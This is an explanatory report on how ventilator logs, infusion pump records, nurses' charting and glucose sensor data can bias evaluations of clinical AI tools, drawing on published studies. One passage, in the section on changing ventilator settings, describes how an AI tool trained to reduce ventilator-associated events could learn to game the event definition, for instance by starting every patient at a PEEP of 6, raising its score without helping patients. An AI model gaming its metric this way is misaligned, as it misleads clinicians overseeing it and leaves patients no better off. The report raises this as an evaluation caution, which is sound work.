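In Bern, the software recorded ventilator values every two to 15 minutes. Wolffers and colleagues tested it on 131 admissions with three to four weeks of ventilation. When they used the lowest value of each day, the software found 27 of 43 events. It found 42 when they first discarded the lowest 5 per cent of readings, but 39 when they discarded 10 per cent, because this began to remove real changes. A person reviewing plots of the same data found 76 per cent of events.

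The choice of 5 per cent has some basis, because over a full day it removes 72 minutes of readings, which is close to CDC's one hour, although the 72 minutes need not be consecutive. For the hypothetical man, a 5 per cent cut leaves 18 of his 90 minutes at PEEP 5, so there is no event, while a 10 per cent cut removes all 90 and creates an event.

The 98 per cent success rate is probably somewhat too high. The team compared the cut-offs on the same 131 admissions that it used to report accuracy. The reference list also included only events that the software or the reviewer had found, so an event that both missed was not counted as an error.

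Small changes to the rule can alter which patients count as cases even when the total stays the same. Klein Klouwenberg, van Mourik and colleagues (2013), in *Validation of a novel surveillance paradigm for ventilator-associated events*, applied CDC's original rule to minute-by-minute data from 2,080 patients in two Dutch hospitals, then replaced the daily minimum with the 10th percentile. Each version found 152 cases, but only 116 were the same.

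| Version of the rule | Events per 1,000 ventilator days | Hazard ratio for death |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0 | 4.33 |
| 10th percentile | Same number of cases | 6.26 |
| Changed handling of intermittent ventilation | 24.9 | 2.40 |

(A hazard ratio of 4.33 means that patients with an event died at 4.33 times the rate of comparable patients without one.)

Matching totals therefore don't show that two systems identify the same patients, so an evaluator using these events as labels needs to compare the lists case by case. The events are also a poor proxy for pneumonia. Klein Klouwenberg and colleagues found that the original rule detected only 38 of the 115 patients in whom the hospitals' own prospective surveillance had found pneumonia.

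A new record system can by itself change the count of ventilator-associated events. *Increasing rates of ventilator-associated events* (Dash, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) describes a health system that switched EHRs in December 2021 and changed its counting process at the same time. The rate of infection-related events rose markedly, by 0.32 per 100 ventilator days. Two doctors who checked the 2022 cases by hand could not find the qualifying settings in five patients' flowsheets.

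Dash and colleagues suspect that automated counting picks up brief or false changes that have little clinical meaning. COVID-19 also contributed, accounting for 23 per cent of patients with events in 2022, so the new system can't be the only cause. Even so, a switch like this can distort a before-and-after test of an AI tool, just as a filter update can.

### Changing the setting to change the count

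PEEP and FiO2 are treatment decisions as well as signs of illness, so staff can change the number of events without changing how sick their patients are.

Neumann, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Knobmanship*, reviewed 137 events at Nebraska Medicine in 2022 and judged that 56 (41 per cent) followed a change in settings with no preceding shortage of oxygen. In 82 of the 137, staff had raised PEEP from 5 to 8, the smallest increase that counts.

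The hospital then asked one neurological intensive care unit to start patients at a PEEP of 6 instead of 5. A later increase to 8 is then only 2 cmH2O and no longer qualifies as an event. The unit recorded one event in two months, compared with an average of ten in similar quarters of the previous two years. Staff reported no harm to patients. The comparison is rough because it sets two months against three and covers one unit, but we would expect a fall of that size from the way the definition counts PEEP increases.

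A hospital in Toledo tried a larger increase in starting pressure, from 5 to 8 cmH2O, with less clear results. Barnett, Maqsood and colleagues (2021) report in *Does a Starting Positive End-Expiratory Pressure of 8 cmH2O Decrease the Probability* that events without signs of infection fell from 7.1 to 4.4 per 1,000 ventilator days. They conclude that the policy is unlikely to work because the change was not statistically significant.

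However, their test was demanding because it would have signalled a change only after more than 93 days without such an event. A rough calculation from the published counts and rates suggests that chance alone would produce a difference this large only about one time in 30. The study is still a before-and-after comparison at one hospital, and the policy exempted neurosurgical patients.

Barnett and colleagues describe the counting system as "prone to manipulation". An AI tool that recommends ventilator settings could manipulate it without anyone intending to, because its recommendations directly influence the numbers that define the event. A tool trained to reduce events could learn to start every patient at a PEEP of 6, or to suggest 75 minutes at a lower pressure each day, which would improve its score even if patients did no better. A fair test needs outcomes that the settings do not define,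 such as blood oxygen, days on the ventilator and survival.

### Pump logs and the medication record

An infusion pump logs each start, stop, rate change and alarm, with the time and the volume delivered. The hospital's separate medication record contains the doctor's order and the nurse's documentation of what the patient received. The nurse might add an entry only when starting a new bag or changing a dose.

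Suppose the woman whose pressure fell at 02:10 received noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. Her nurse was busy and filled in the medication record afterwards:

| | Pump log | Medication record |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 02:18, at 4 mL an hour | 02:30, at 4 mL an hour |
| Increase | 02:21, to 8 mL an hour | None |
| Decrease | 02:35, to 4 mL an hour | None |
| Stop | 03:10 | 03:00 |
| Volume delivered | 4.4 mL | 2.0 mL |

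The medication record has the right drug and a rate that the pump did use, but it implies less than half of the true dose. The timing error is worse for an evaluation. The pump log shows that treatment started four minutes before her pressure recovered at 02:22, but the medication record puts the start eight minutes after. An evaluator using the record might conclude that the episode ended by itself and that a warning at 02:05 was unnecessary.

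Automatic pump documentation can close much of this gap. The nurse scans the patient's wristband, the drug and the pump to link them. In many such systems, the EHR can send the ordered rate to the pump, so the nurse only has to check it and press start. The pump then sends its starts, stops, rate changes and volumes to the EHR, where the nurse reviews and accepts them.

This leaves the medication record with the same weaknesses as other auto-charting. If a nurse starts an infusion in an emergency without scanning the pump, the events may stay in the pump's log without being linked to a patient, and these are often the infusions an evaluator would most like to see.

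To get a dose from a pump log in millilitres an hour, an evaluator also needs the drug's concentration and the patient's weight. At 80 micrograms per mL, 4 mL an hour gives a 70-kilogram patient 0.076 micrograms per kilogram per minute. If the pharmacy supplied a bag at double strength and the evaluator used the usual concentration, every calculated dose would be half the true value.

Research datasets can record ventilation in much more detail than infusions. *Respiratory mechanics and patient–ventilator interaction dataset from the ICU* (Santos-Pulpón, Suñol and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings from 155 adults in a hospital near Barcelona. A system sampled the ventilator and monitor signals 200 times a second and analysed about 19.7 million breaths. The published tables hold one value for every ten minutes, but give the noradrenaline dose only once a day.

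With those data, a researcher can see blood pressure rise at 14:20 but cannot tell whether a nurse had just increased the drug dose. A model trained on the data might mistake the effects of treatment for natural recovery. The detailed recordings also cover only 53.7 per cent of the available hours, and Santos-Pulpón and colleagues attribute the gaps at least partly to technical problems.

Pump logs also leave out drugs that staff inject by hand. Avidan, Dotan and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of manual entry of drug administration data into an anesthesia information*, had a trained observer watch 57 operations in Jerusalem and note every drug the anaesthetists gave. Of 596 doses, 90 (15.1 per cent) were missing from the electronic record. Among the doses that staff did record, the amount matched the observer's notes in 92.5 per cent, and the time was within ten minutes in 96.2 per cent.

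The missing doses followed a pattern. Anaesthetists failed to record 34 of 76 doses of cardiovascular drugs (45 per cent), all of them ephedrine or phenylephrine, which raise blood pressure. They were most likely to leave these drugs out during the main part of the operation, when they usually have more time. Avidan and colleagues suggest that staff may have thought the doses unimportant or "self-incriminating", since unstable pressure at that stage can look like poor technique. But the missing ephedrine doses averaged 9.7 mg, compared with 6.7 mg for the recorded ones, which counts against the idea that staff left out only trivial amounts.

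A hospital evaluating a tool that predicts low blood pressure might count doses of these drugs as a sign of how often patients became unstable, but nearly half the doses would be missing from the record. Connecting the pumps would not recover the missing doses, because the anaesthetists gave them from syringes.

### A direct comparison of three kinds of record in Indiana

Rogerson and colleagues checked the charting of vital signs, ventilator settings and infusions in the same patients. In June 2025, a researcher visited a children's intensive care unit in Indianapolis 18 times and made 110 observations of 27 children on ventilators. The team compared charted vital signs with the monitor's stored data, and charted ventilator settings and infusions with what the researcher saw on the devices.

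The team set a limit of 10 per cent for acceptable disagreement. For each vital sign, it divided the typical difference between the two records by the typical value:

| Vital sign | Typical difference | As a percentage | Within 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpO2 | 2.0 points | 2.1% | Yes |
| Systolic pressure, arterial line | 4.0 mmHg | 4.5% | Yes |
| Diastolic pressure, arterial line | 3.8 mmHg | 7.6% | Yes |
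| Systolic pressure, cuff | 8.3 mmHg | 8.4% | Yes |
| Respiratory rate | 2.0 breaths a minute | 9.8% | Yes |
| Heart rate | 11.4 beats a minute | 10.1% | No |
| Carbon dioxide in exhaled breath | 4.0 mmHg | 10.9% | No |
| Diastolic pressure, cuff | 9.0 mmHg | 15.3% | No |

The pass marks are of little use on their own. Heart rate missed its limit by about a tenth of a beat per minute. The 10 per cent limit for SpO2 is far too loose, because it would accept a charted 96 when the monitor showed 87, the difference between a comfortable child and one who needs help. The actual difference of two points is much smaller, but it can still move a child across a treatment threshold. Some outliers were large, including a heart rate difference of 87 beats per minute.

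Charted ventilator settings almost always matched the observed ones. The typical difference was zero for all six numerical settings, and the ventilation mode agreed in 105 of 110 observations. Rogerson and colleagues attribute this to how seldom staff change the settings. But they accepted charted values up to 12 hours from the observation, so even a late entry would match if the setting hadn't changed. The study therefore can't show whether staff recorded changes promptly.

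The maximum difference in the ventilator's respiratory rate is given as 34 breaths a minute in the abstract and text, but as 3 in the results table. The discrepancy matters to anyone looking for rare but serious errors, because a difference of 3 is an ordinary change of setting, while 34 would probably mean that someone had typed a number into the wrong field.

Infusions matched much less often. The team checked two tables in the EHR, one of doctors' orders and one of doses that nurses had scanned:

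| Table | Average agreement with the pump | Total errors | Wrong dose | Missing or no longer running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 30.8% | 208 | 97 | 111 |
| Administration | 31.4% | 199 | 24 | 175 |

The two tables contain different kinds of error, probably for different reasons. In an emergency, a doctor may ask for a change aloud and update the order later, which leaves the old dose in the order table. Nurses often scan an infusion when they start it and again when they replace the bag, so the administration table can have long gaps. For noradrenaline and adrenaline, which staff adjust minute by minute in the sickest children, the median error rate was 100 per cent in both tables.

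The true accuracy of the records may be higher than 31 per cent. The team matched each observation to the closest entry in either direction, up to 24 hours away. But a medication record is a list of changes, and each dose applies until the next entry. Suppose a nurse correctly records 0.05 at 02:00 and an increase to 0.10 at 10:00, and the researcher sees 0.05 on the pump at 09:30. The closest entry is the one at 10:00, so this method counts an error even though the record is correct.

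It is also unclear whether an infusion that had run unchanged for more than a day counted as missing. The 31 per cent figure appears to be an average across 11 drugs, which would give a drug that few children received as much weight as a common one.

Even so, these problems are unlikely to account for most of the 175 missing or outdated entries in the administration table, because a wide matching window should help match records more often than it hinders matching. It would be safest for hospitals to check their own infusion records against pump logs before using them to test an AI tool, treating each recorded dose as in effect until the next change. The Indiana study covers one unit in daytime for less than a month, so the size of the gap elsewhere is unknown.

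### From sensor current to glucose reading

A continuous glucose monitor does not measure blood glucose directly. An enzyme on the sensor reacts with glucose in the fluid between the cells under the skin, and the reaction produces a small electric current. Software converts the current into a glucose value. In its simplest form, the conversion is

glucose = (*I* − *I*₀) / *S*

where *I* is the current, *I*₀ is the background current that would flow without any glucose, and *S* is the sensor's sensitivity.

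Suppose a glucose sensor's software assumes a background current of 2 nanoamps and a sensitivity of 0.1 nanoamps per mg/dL of glucose. A current of 12 nanoamps then gives a reading of 100 mg/dL (5.6 mmol/L). If the sensitivity drops to 0.08 over several days and the software doesn't correct for it, the same glucose level produces a current of 10 nanoamps and a reading of 80 mg/dL. Manufacturers calibrate many of today's sensors at the factory, and some also let users enter a fingerstick result to correct drift. A sudden step in the record may therefore come from a calibration rather than a change in the patient's glucose.

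The software also smooths the signal, and glucose takes time to move from the blood into the tissue. Together these delays typically put the reading about five to 15 minutes behind the blood. The lag hardly matters while glucose is steady. But if glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute and the lag is ten minutes, the sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high. The blood is then already at 50 mg/dL when the sensor reaches 70, the usual threshold for low glucose.

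An evaluator who takes labels from the sensor would therefore overstate how much warning an AI tool gives. If the tool sounds an alarm 20 minutes before the sensor reads 70, the patient's blood glucose reaches 70 only ten minutes after the alarm.

### Live readings and the record left afterwards

The stored glucose record can differ from what a tool or nurse saw at the time. If a sensor loses its connection while a patient is away for a scan, many devices store the readings and send them when the connection returns. The archive then looks complete, although a tool running live would have received nothing during the gap. Evaluators need to know when each reading was taken and when it arrived, just as they need both chart time and entry time for a nurse's entries.

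Some systems also recalculate old readings. A live filter can use only past and present values, but software that processes the data later can use what came next. Suppose glucose falls steadily by 6 mg/dL every five minutes, the live filter averages the latest three readings, and the later version averages each reading with its two neighbours:

| Time | 03:00 | 03:05 | 03:10 | 03:15 | 03:20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
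| Unsmoothed | 82 | 76 | 70 | 64 | 58 |
| Live | 88 | 82 | 76 | 70 | 64 |
| Recalculated later | 82 | 76 | 70 | 64 | 58 |

The recalculated record first shows a value below 70 at 03:15, and the live record at 03:20. The recalculated values are closer to the truth, so they make good labels. Using them as inputs, however, would make a tool under test seem to react five minutes sooner than it could in use, because the value for 03:15 includes the reading from 03:20.

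### Blood tests before charting

Because of drift and lag, hospitals often ask staff to confirm a sensor reading with a blood test before acting on it or charting it. Under a typical rule, staff can accept the reading if it is within 20 per cent of a fingerstick result, or within 20 mg/dL when glucose is below 100 mg/dL. They may repeat the check at set intervals, before treating a low reading, and whenever symptoms don't match the reading. Some hospitals also forbid relying on the sensor alone in certain conditions, as the intensive care protocol described earlier does for patients in shock.

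A glucose sensor accepted as accurate can still mislead an evaluation. If the blood test gives 190 mg/dL and the sensor reads 158, the sensor passes because the difference is only 17 per cent. But the blood result is above 180, a common upper limit for hospital patients, and the sensor reading is well below it.

The chart also contains a skewed selection of blood tests. Blood glucose meters often send their results to the EHR automatically, while the sensor's readings may stay in a separate system unless a nurse types them in. If nurses test the blood whenever the sensor reads below 70, the chart will contain many tests that expose false low readings but hardly any that expose false normal ones, because nobody had a reason to check. An evaluator could learn from such a chart how often the alarms were wrong, but not how many low episodes the sensor missed. Blood tests done at fixed times,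 whatever the sensor shows, can be used to measure both.

### An insulin system judged by its own sensor

An automated insulin system connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump. Every few minutes, its software reads the sensor and adjusts the dose to bring glucose towards a target. Trials commonly report time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between two limits.

If the same sensor supplies both the doses and the result, its errors affect the two groups in a trial differently. Suppose there are three patients in each group, and in each group one sensor reads 30 mg/dL too high, one is correct and one reads 30 too low. The automated system holds every sensor reading at 120. In the other group, nurses use fingerstick tests and hold everyone's blood glucose at 170. The desired range is 100 to 180:

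| Sensor error | Automated: sensor | Automated: blood | Nurses: sensor | Nurses: blood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 too high | 120 | 90 | 200 | 170 |
| None | 120 | 120 | 170 | 170 |
| 30 too low | 120 | 150 | 140 | 170 |
| **Patients in range** | **3 of 3** | **2 of 3** | **2 of 3** | **3 of 3** |

The automated system controls glucose better than the nurses when judged by sensor readings, but worse when judged by blood measurements. The system corrects every deviation its sensor detects, so the only ones left are deviations in the patient's actual glucose that the sensor misses. In the nurses' group, the sensor's errors don't affect treatment, but they make good control look worse.

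These numbers are chosen to produce a reversal, and real sensors rarely keep a constant error for days. Errors of this size would not erase a large real benefit. But the bias always favours the automated system, and it can hide low glucose, the most dangerous side effect of insulin. The loop is tighter here than in the Athens blood pressure trial, where one platform supplied both the prediction and the outcome but staff decided on the treatment.

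Trials can reduce the problem by having every patient wear a second sensor that the insulin system cannot read. If the second sensor's errors are unrelated to the first's, it can detect the patient whose blood glucose is at 90 even when the first sensor does not. A different make is preferable because two sensors of the same model may share a lag and react to the same drugs.

Laboratory glucose is a stronger check because staff draw blood at fixed times and measure it on a separate analyser, which avoids sensor error. Hourly samples can still miss short episodes. Fingerstick results used to calibrate the system's own sensor are much less useful, because the calibration has already pulled the sensor's readings towards them.

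In longer trials, researchers can also measure HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin in the blood that has glucose attached. It reflects average glucose over roughly two to three months and doesn't depend on any sensor. However, errors that cancel out don't show up in an average. In the example, mean blood glucose in the automated group is 120, which matches the sensor readings, so the group's mean HbA1c would not reveal that one patient's glucose was low. HbA1c also barely changes during a week in hospital, and a blood transfusion can distort it, so scheduled laboratory tests are the more useful safeguard for a trial on a hospital ward.

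## How does the choice of record change an AI tool's measured performance?

The same tool can score higher or lower on the same patients depending on which record is used. Using charted vital signs instead of raw telemetry can change the tool's inputs, which episodes count as events, and when each event appears to start.

### Labels: the same alerts scored four ways

Suppose a hospital runs an AI tool that warns of low blood pressure, and the monitor shows low pressure in 100 of 1,000 stays. The tool alerts on 120 stays, and 70 of those alerts are correct. Its sensitivity (the share of events it caught) is 70 per cent, and its precision (the share of alerts that were correct) is 58 per cent.

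Now suppose the evaluator takes the labels from the chart, which contains only 26 of the 100 episodes, about the share that Kim and Jin found at Stanford. The result depends on which 26 they are:

| Source of labels | Events | Events with an alert | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 100 | 70 | 70% | 58% |
| Chart, if charting is unrelated to alerts | 26 | 18 | 69% | 15% |
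| Chart, if alerts prompt nurses to chart | 26 | 24 | 92% | 20% |
| Chart, if alerts lead to quick treatment | 26 | 10 | 38% | 8% |

If charting is unrelated to the alerts, the charted episodes are a fair sample of all 100, so sensitivity hardly changes. The estimate is less certain, though, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 50 to 84 per cent instead of 60 to 78. Precision falls sharply because 52 correct alerts now count as false alarms, and the low figure might lead a hospital to reject a useful tool.

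Alerts can also prompt charting. A nurse who receives an alert may go to the bedside, see the low pressure and file it, but no alert prompts anyone to record the episodes that the tool missed. Researchers who study medical tests call this verification bias. Hospitals often run a new tool silently before they show its alerts to staff. In this example, measured sensitivity would rise from 69 to 92 per cent when the alerts went live, although the tool would still catch the same 70 episodes out of 100. The rise could easily be mistaken for an improvement in the tool. A tool that also drafts chart entries would influence its own labels even more directly.

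The last row shows the opposite error. Staff respond to an alert by giving a drug, blood pressure recovers within minutes, and nobody charts the dip. Episodes without an alert last longer and are charted more often, so the tool looks poor partly because staff acted on its alerts.

A short formula covers all three charted rows. Let *s* be the true sensitivity, *a* the share of alerted episodes that reach the chart, and *b* the share of missed episodes that do:

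charted sensitivity = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

charted precision = true precision × *a*

Measured sensitivity is therefore correct whenever *a* and *b* are equal, even if the chart is sparse. It is too high if *a* is larger, as in the third row, where *a* is 24 out of 70 and *b* is 2 out of 30, and too low if *b* is larger. Measured precision can only fall, as long as every charted episode is real.

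Charted labels can also reverse the ranking of two tools. Suppose a second tool catches only 50 of the 100 episodes, but these are mostly long ones, which nurses chart more often. If it catches 22 of the 26 charted episodes, its measured sensitivity is 85 per cent, so it appears better than the first tool, which measured 69 per cent.

The area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than chance, can change little even when precision falls sharply. If charting is unrelated to the alerts and the true AUC is 0.85, charted labels lower the measured AUC only to about 0.82, while measured precision falls to about a quarter of its true value. The AUC changes little because the 74 uncharted episodes are a small part of the 974 stays that now count as normal.

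These figures are invented. No published study appears to have scored one deployed tool against both charted and monitor labels for the same patients, so the size of the error in real hospitals is unknown.

### Warning time

Warning time is the gap between an alert and the event, so charting the event late makes the warning time look longer. The invented patient's pressure fell at 02:10. Suppose the nurse had charted a pressure of 58 at 02:20 and the evaluator had taken that as the start of the event. An alert at 02:05 would then seem to come 15 minutes ahead instead of five. An alert at 02:13, three minutes after the pressure fell, would seem to come seven minutes ahead.

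At Stanford, the median delay in charting low blood pressure was 15 minutes, three times the five-minute forecasting step of the model by Long and colleagues.

Late labels can also make a good tool look worse. An evaluator who counts an alert as correct only when the event follows within ten minutes will score the warning at 02:05 as a false alarm and the late alert at 02:13 as a success.

Charted times can also shorten the measured warning. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. It used the time of the last vital sign charted on the ward as the time of death or transfer to intensive care. If a nurse last charted a patient's vital signs at 08:00 and the patient was transferred at 10:00, the measured warning for every score would be two hours too short.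 At the high-risk threshold, the median warning was 11 hours for eCART, the most accurate score, and one hour for the Epic Deterioration Index, so an error of an hour or two would matter much more for the Epic index.

A label can also come late because of how researchers define the event. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians, who read descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On average, they suggested starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard definition that many models use as their label. A model's warning four hours before that point would look early, but it would come three hours after these clinicians would have started antibiotics.

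### One model and two data pipelines

A tool in use has only the data that have arrived so far, but evaluators usually test it on the later, corrected record. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured how much this difference changed one model's score.

The model gives each patient at the University of Michigan's hospital a daily risk of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea and spreads in hospitals. The team ran it silently on 26,864 hospital stays between July 2020 and June 2021, using a feed that delivered new data within eight hours. Its earlier tests had used a research warehouse, where entries typically arrived between a day and a week after staff made them. The team later extracted the 2020–21 patients from the warehouse as well, which gave three results for the same model:

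| Patients | Source of inputs | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Warehouse | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | Warehouse | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | Live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

(The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, so lower is better.)

A hospital would notice that the AUC fell by 0.011 between the first row and the last. The middle row separates the effect of the period from that of the data pipeline. The AUC rose by 0.005 between the two warehouse rows, which differ only in period, and fell by 0.016 between the two rows for 2020–21, which differ only in data pipeline. Ötles and colleagues call this second change "infrastructure shift".

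The Brier score, by contrast, worsened by 0.023 with the change of period and by only 0.003 with the change of pipeline. The claim in the paper's abstract that the performance gap is mainly due to infrastructure shift therefore holds only for how well the model ranks patients.

The evidence is weak even for ranking, because only 188 patients in 2020–21 developed the infection and the fall in performance due to the pipeline was not statistically significant. The risk scores were also far too high to use as probabilities. A model that gave every patient the average risk of 0.7 per cent would have a Brier score of about 0.007.

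The team then replaced one group of inputs at a time in the live data with the warehouse version to find which ones caused the loss. The warehouse's medication history raised the AUC from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first half of the study. Its vital signs lowered the AUC by 0.003, so late or corrected vital signs don't seem to explain the loss. Outages explain some of the largest errors. The live pipeline failed on 10 days, and 41 of the 46 stays whose risk scores differed most included many of those days.

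This study compares two extracts of health records for predicting infection risk, so its results apply to telemetry only by analogy. Vital signs supplied 17 of the model's 8,070 inputs. A delay of several hours probably matters little for a daily infection score, but it would make a tool that forecasts blood pressure minutes ahead unusable.

A similar effect may have influenced the comparison of six scores at Yale New Haven. Edelson and colleagues used the Epic Deterioration Index and Rothman Index values that the hospitals had already recorded, but calculated the other four scores, including eCART, afterwards. If the data were more complete by then, those four scores had an advantage. The size of this advantage is unknown, and it may explain little of eCART's lead.

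### Informative measurement

Charted values carry information that automatic readings lack, because someone chose to take or file them at a particular time. Measurement is informative when the existence or timing of a reading helps predict the outcome, regardless of the reading's value.

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) compared how well the results and the timing of laboratory tests predicted three-year survival, using data from 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. Timing included the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test. Of the 174 tests where either the result or the timing improved on predictions from age, sex and race, timing was the better predictor for 118.

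The effect can be large. Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. had a three-year survival rate of 85.4 per cent, lower than that of patients tested at 4 p.m. whose counts were abnormally low (93.0 per cent) or high (91.4 per cent). Doctors usually order a test at 4 a.m. only for someone who is already ill. This explains only part of the difference, because early tests are also more common among inpatients, and Agniel and colleagues found that the setting accounted for some of it.

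How often vital signs are charted can also predict a patient's outcome. Earlier research cited by Agniel and colleagues found that patients were more likely to have a cardiac arrest if their nurses recorded vital signs more often. Suppose two patients both have a latest MAP of 70. One has readings at 02:00 and 03:00, and the other at 02:40, 02:50, 02:55 and 03:00. A model trained on charts may learn to rate the second patient as higher risk. It will often be right, but it will be detecting a risk that the nurse already suspects.

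A model that treats frequent readings as a sign of a nurse's alarm could fail if the hospital switched its input from the chart to the monitor, because every patient would then have frequent readings. Turning on auto-charting might cause the same problem.

Models can predict well from clinicians' actions and basic patient details. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) used data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The model received first-day billing charges and demographic and admission details, but no vital signs or test results. It predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, while the best published model using full records reached 0.95.

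That comparison doesn't prove that the full-record model relied on the same information. The two models covered different patients, and charges reflect patients' illness as well as clinicians' suspicions. A ventilator charge, for example, shows that the patient could not breathe adequately alone. But 0.89 is a useful benchmark, because a model that does no better may add little to what clinicians already know.

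A widely used sepsis tool provides a more direct test. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the Epic sepsis model in 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan. They scored each stay by the tool's highest prediction up to a chosen time:

| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
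| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 84.8 per cent of sepsis cases, at least one sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Much of the tool's apparent performance therefore came from predictions made after clinicians had begun to respond.

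The scoring method may exaggerate the fall because it uses each patient's highest prediction. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, so they had few earlier predictions, while patients without sepsis could have days of them. This gives patients without sepsis more chances to score high and could help explain an AUC below 0.5.

An AI tool can legitimately use clinicians' suspicion. Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes CONCERN, a warning system that deliberately uses the frequency and timing of nurses' assessments. It can help by making one nurse's worry visible to the whole team. Evaluators still need to know what a tool's performance depends on, because a tool like this relies on nurses continuing to chart as they did before.

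One check is to train a control model on measurement times alone and compare its performance with the full model's. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* uses control analyses of this kind to estimate how much measurement patterns contribute to its model's predictions.

### Charted and continuous inputs for the same prediction

Several studies have held the outcome fixed and changed the inputs. The most relevant comes from the University of Virginia, where Moss, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Cardiorespiratory dynamics measured from continuous ECG monitoring improves detection of deterioration*, studied 8,105 admissions to three wards with continuous heart monitoring. They predicted whether a patient would deteriorate within 24 hours, which usually meant an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Their measure, the C-statistic, has the same meaning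 as the AUC here:

| Inputs | C-statistic |
|---|---|
| Laboratory results | 0.63 |
| Continuous ECG | 0.65 |
| Charted vital signs | 0.69 |
| Charted vital signs and ECG | 0.70 |
| Charted vital signs and laboratory results | 0.71 |
| All three | 0.73 |

Charted vital signs did better than the continuous ECG, even though the charted breathing rates were crude, with more than a third at exactly 16, 18 or 20 breaths a minute. But the charted set also included blood pressure, SpO2, temperature, oxygen flow and level of consciousness, while the ECG supplied only heart rhythm and an estimate of breathing. The result therefore does not show that charting a vital sign is better than monitoring it.

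The choice of outcome may also have favoured charted vital signs, because staff use them partly to decide on transfers to intensive care, so the charted values help to cause the event that the model predicts. ECG data existed for only 395 of the 755 deteriorations, and a test that requires monitor data would leave out the rest.

A newer benchmark compares inputs across more settings. Peng, Hobley and colleagues (2026), in *Actionwave*, set 20 prediction tasks using data from intensive care, surgery and an emergency department. For the first two settings, the average AUCs were:

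| Setting | Waveforms only | Health record only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care (MIMIC-III) | 0.606 | 0.632 | 0.622 |
| Surgery (VitalDB) | 0.634 | 0.690 | 0.712 |

In intensive care, combining waveforms with the health record gave a slightly worse result than the health record alone. In surgery, the combination was best, and every method of combining them improved the prediction of low blood pressure. These averages cover tasks as different as predicting kidney injury and falling oxygen, and the health record presumably contributes much more than vital signs. They are therefore weak evidence of whether a particular blood pressure tool would do better with waveforms.

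Using more waveform history can also raise or lower measured performance. When Peng and colleagues extended the history from five minutes to an hour in the surgical data, the AUC for low blood pressure rose from 0.689 to 0.727, but the AUC for low oxygen fell from 0.635 to 0.625.

Even a short waveform can improve predictions of some outcomes. López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues (2026), in *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration*, added a ten-second ECG to routine records from 27,062 patients. The average AUC across 33 outcomes rose only from 0.858 to 0.865, but for severe lack of oxygen it rose from 0.665 to 0.759. The gain was not significant for 19 of the outcomes.

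Those ECGs were diagnostic recordings rather than continuous telemetry. Both versions of the model made predictions at the same times, always when the patient had an ECG, so the decision to record one cannot explain the gain. The gain might still be different at times when nobody had a reason to order an ECG.

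## What changes when an AI tool helps to write the chart?

An AI tool that drafts chart entries can change the data a hospital later uses to evaluate the tool. Nurses in some American hospitals now file vital signs that software has drafted from their speech, and once filed, these entries look like any others in the flowsheet. Software rules and staff habits already change charted values in ways that inflate scores, but none of the studies and documents discussed here describes a clinical AI tool that has raised its own scores by changing the chart.

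### What the tools draft

A nurse using Microsoft's Dragon Copilot starts a recording in Rover, Epic's mobile app, and speaks her observations while she looks after the patient. The software turns her speech into draft flowsheet entries, which include vital signs by default, according to Microsoft's *Start your first recording (nursing)*. She then reviews, edits and files them. Microsoft suggests phrases such as "Your blood pressure is 118 over 72 and your heart rate is 76."

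A vital sign drafted this way goes through more steps than an auto-charted one. The nurse reads a number off the monitor and says it aloud, speech recognition turns it into text, and a language model picks the flowsheet row. Any of these steps can introduce an error.

The charted time can also be wrong. It is the time of the recording unless the nurse changes it before filing, and Microsoft's *Review your AI output (nursing)* warns that the nurse can't change it after starting to edit. Suppose the invented patient's nurse sees a MAP of 58 at 02:12, treats the patient, and makes the recording at 02:25. Unless the nurse corrects the time before editing, the chart puts the low pressure at 02:25, three minutes after it ended, so the measured warning time will be too long.

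Epic's own tool, Chart with Art, reached inpatient nurses at Mount Sinai Medical Center in Miami Beach in July 2026. According to *Mount Sinai Medical Center Extends Epic's Ambient AI to Inpatient Nursing* (Pennic, 2026), the hospital was the fourth American health system to give the tool to bedside nurses. Pennic describes draft nursing notes and care plans, which a nurse has to confirm, but does not mention vital signs, so Dragon Copilot is the better documented case for charting them.

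### What remains after filing

Before the nurse files them, Dragon Copilot's values are "clearly marked", and she can select one to see the words it came from. Filing removes the highlighting and the link to those words, according to Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs*. The values then "behave like any other flowsheet value" (Microsoft, *Dragon Copilot FAQs (nurse managers)*, 2025). Managers who need a value's source for an audit have to follow the EHR vendor's instructions for displaying it, so the source is probably still stored. An evaluator who exports only values and times won't get it.

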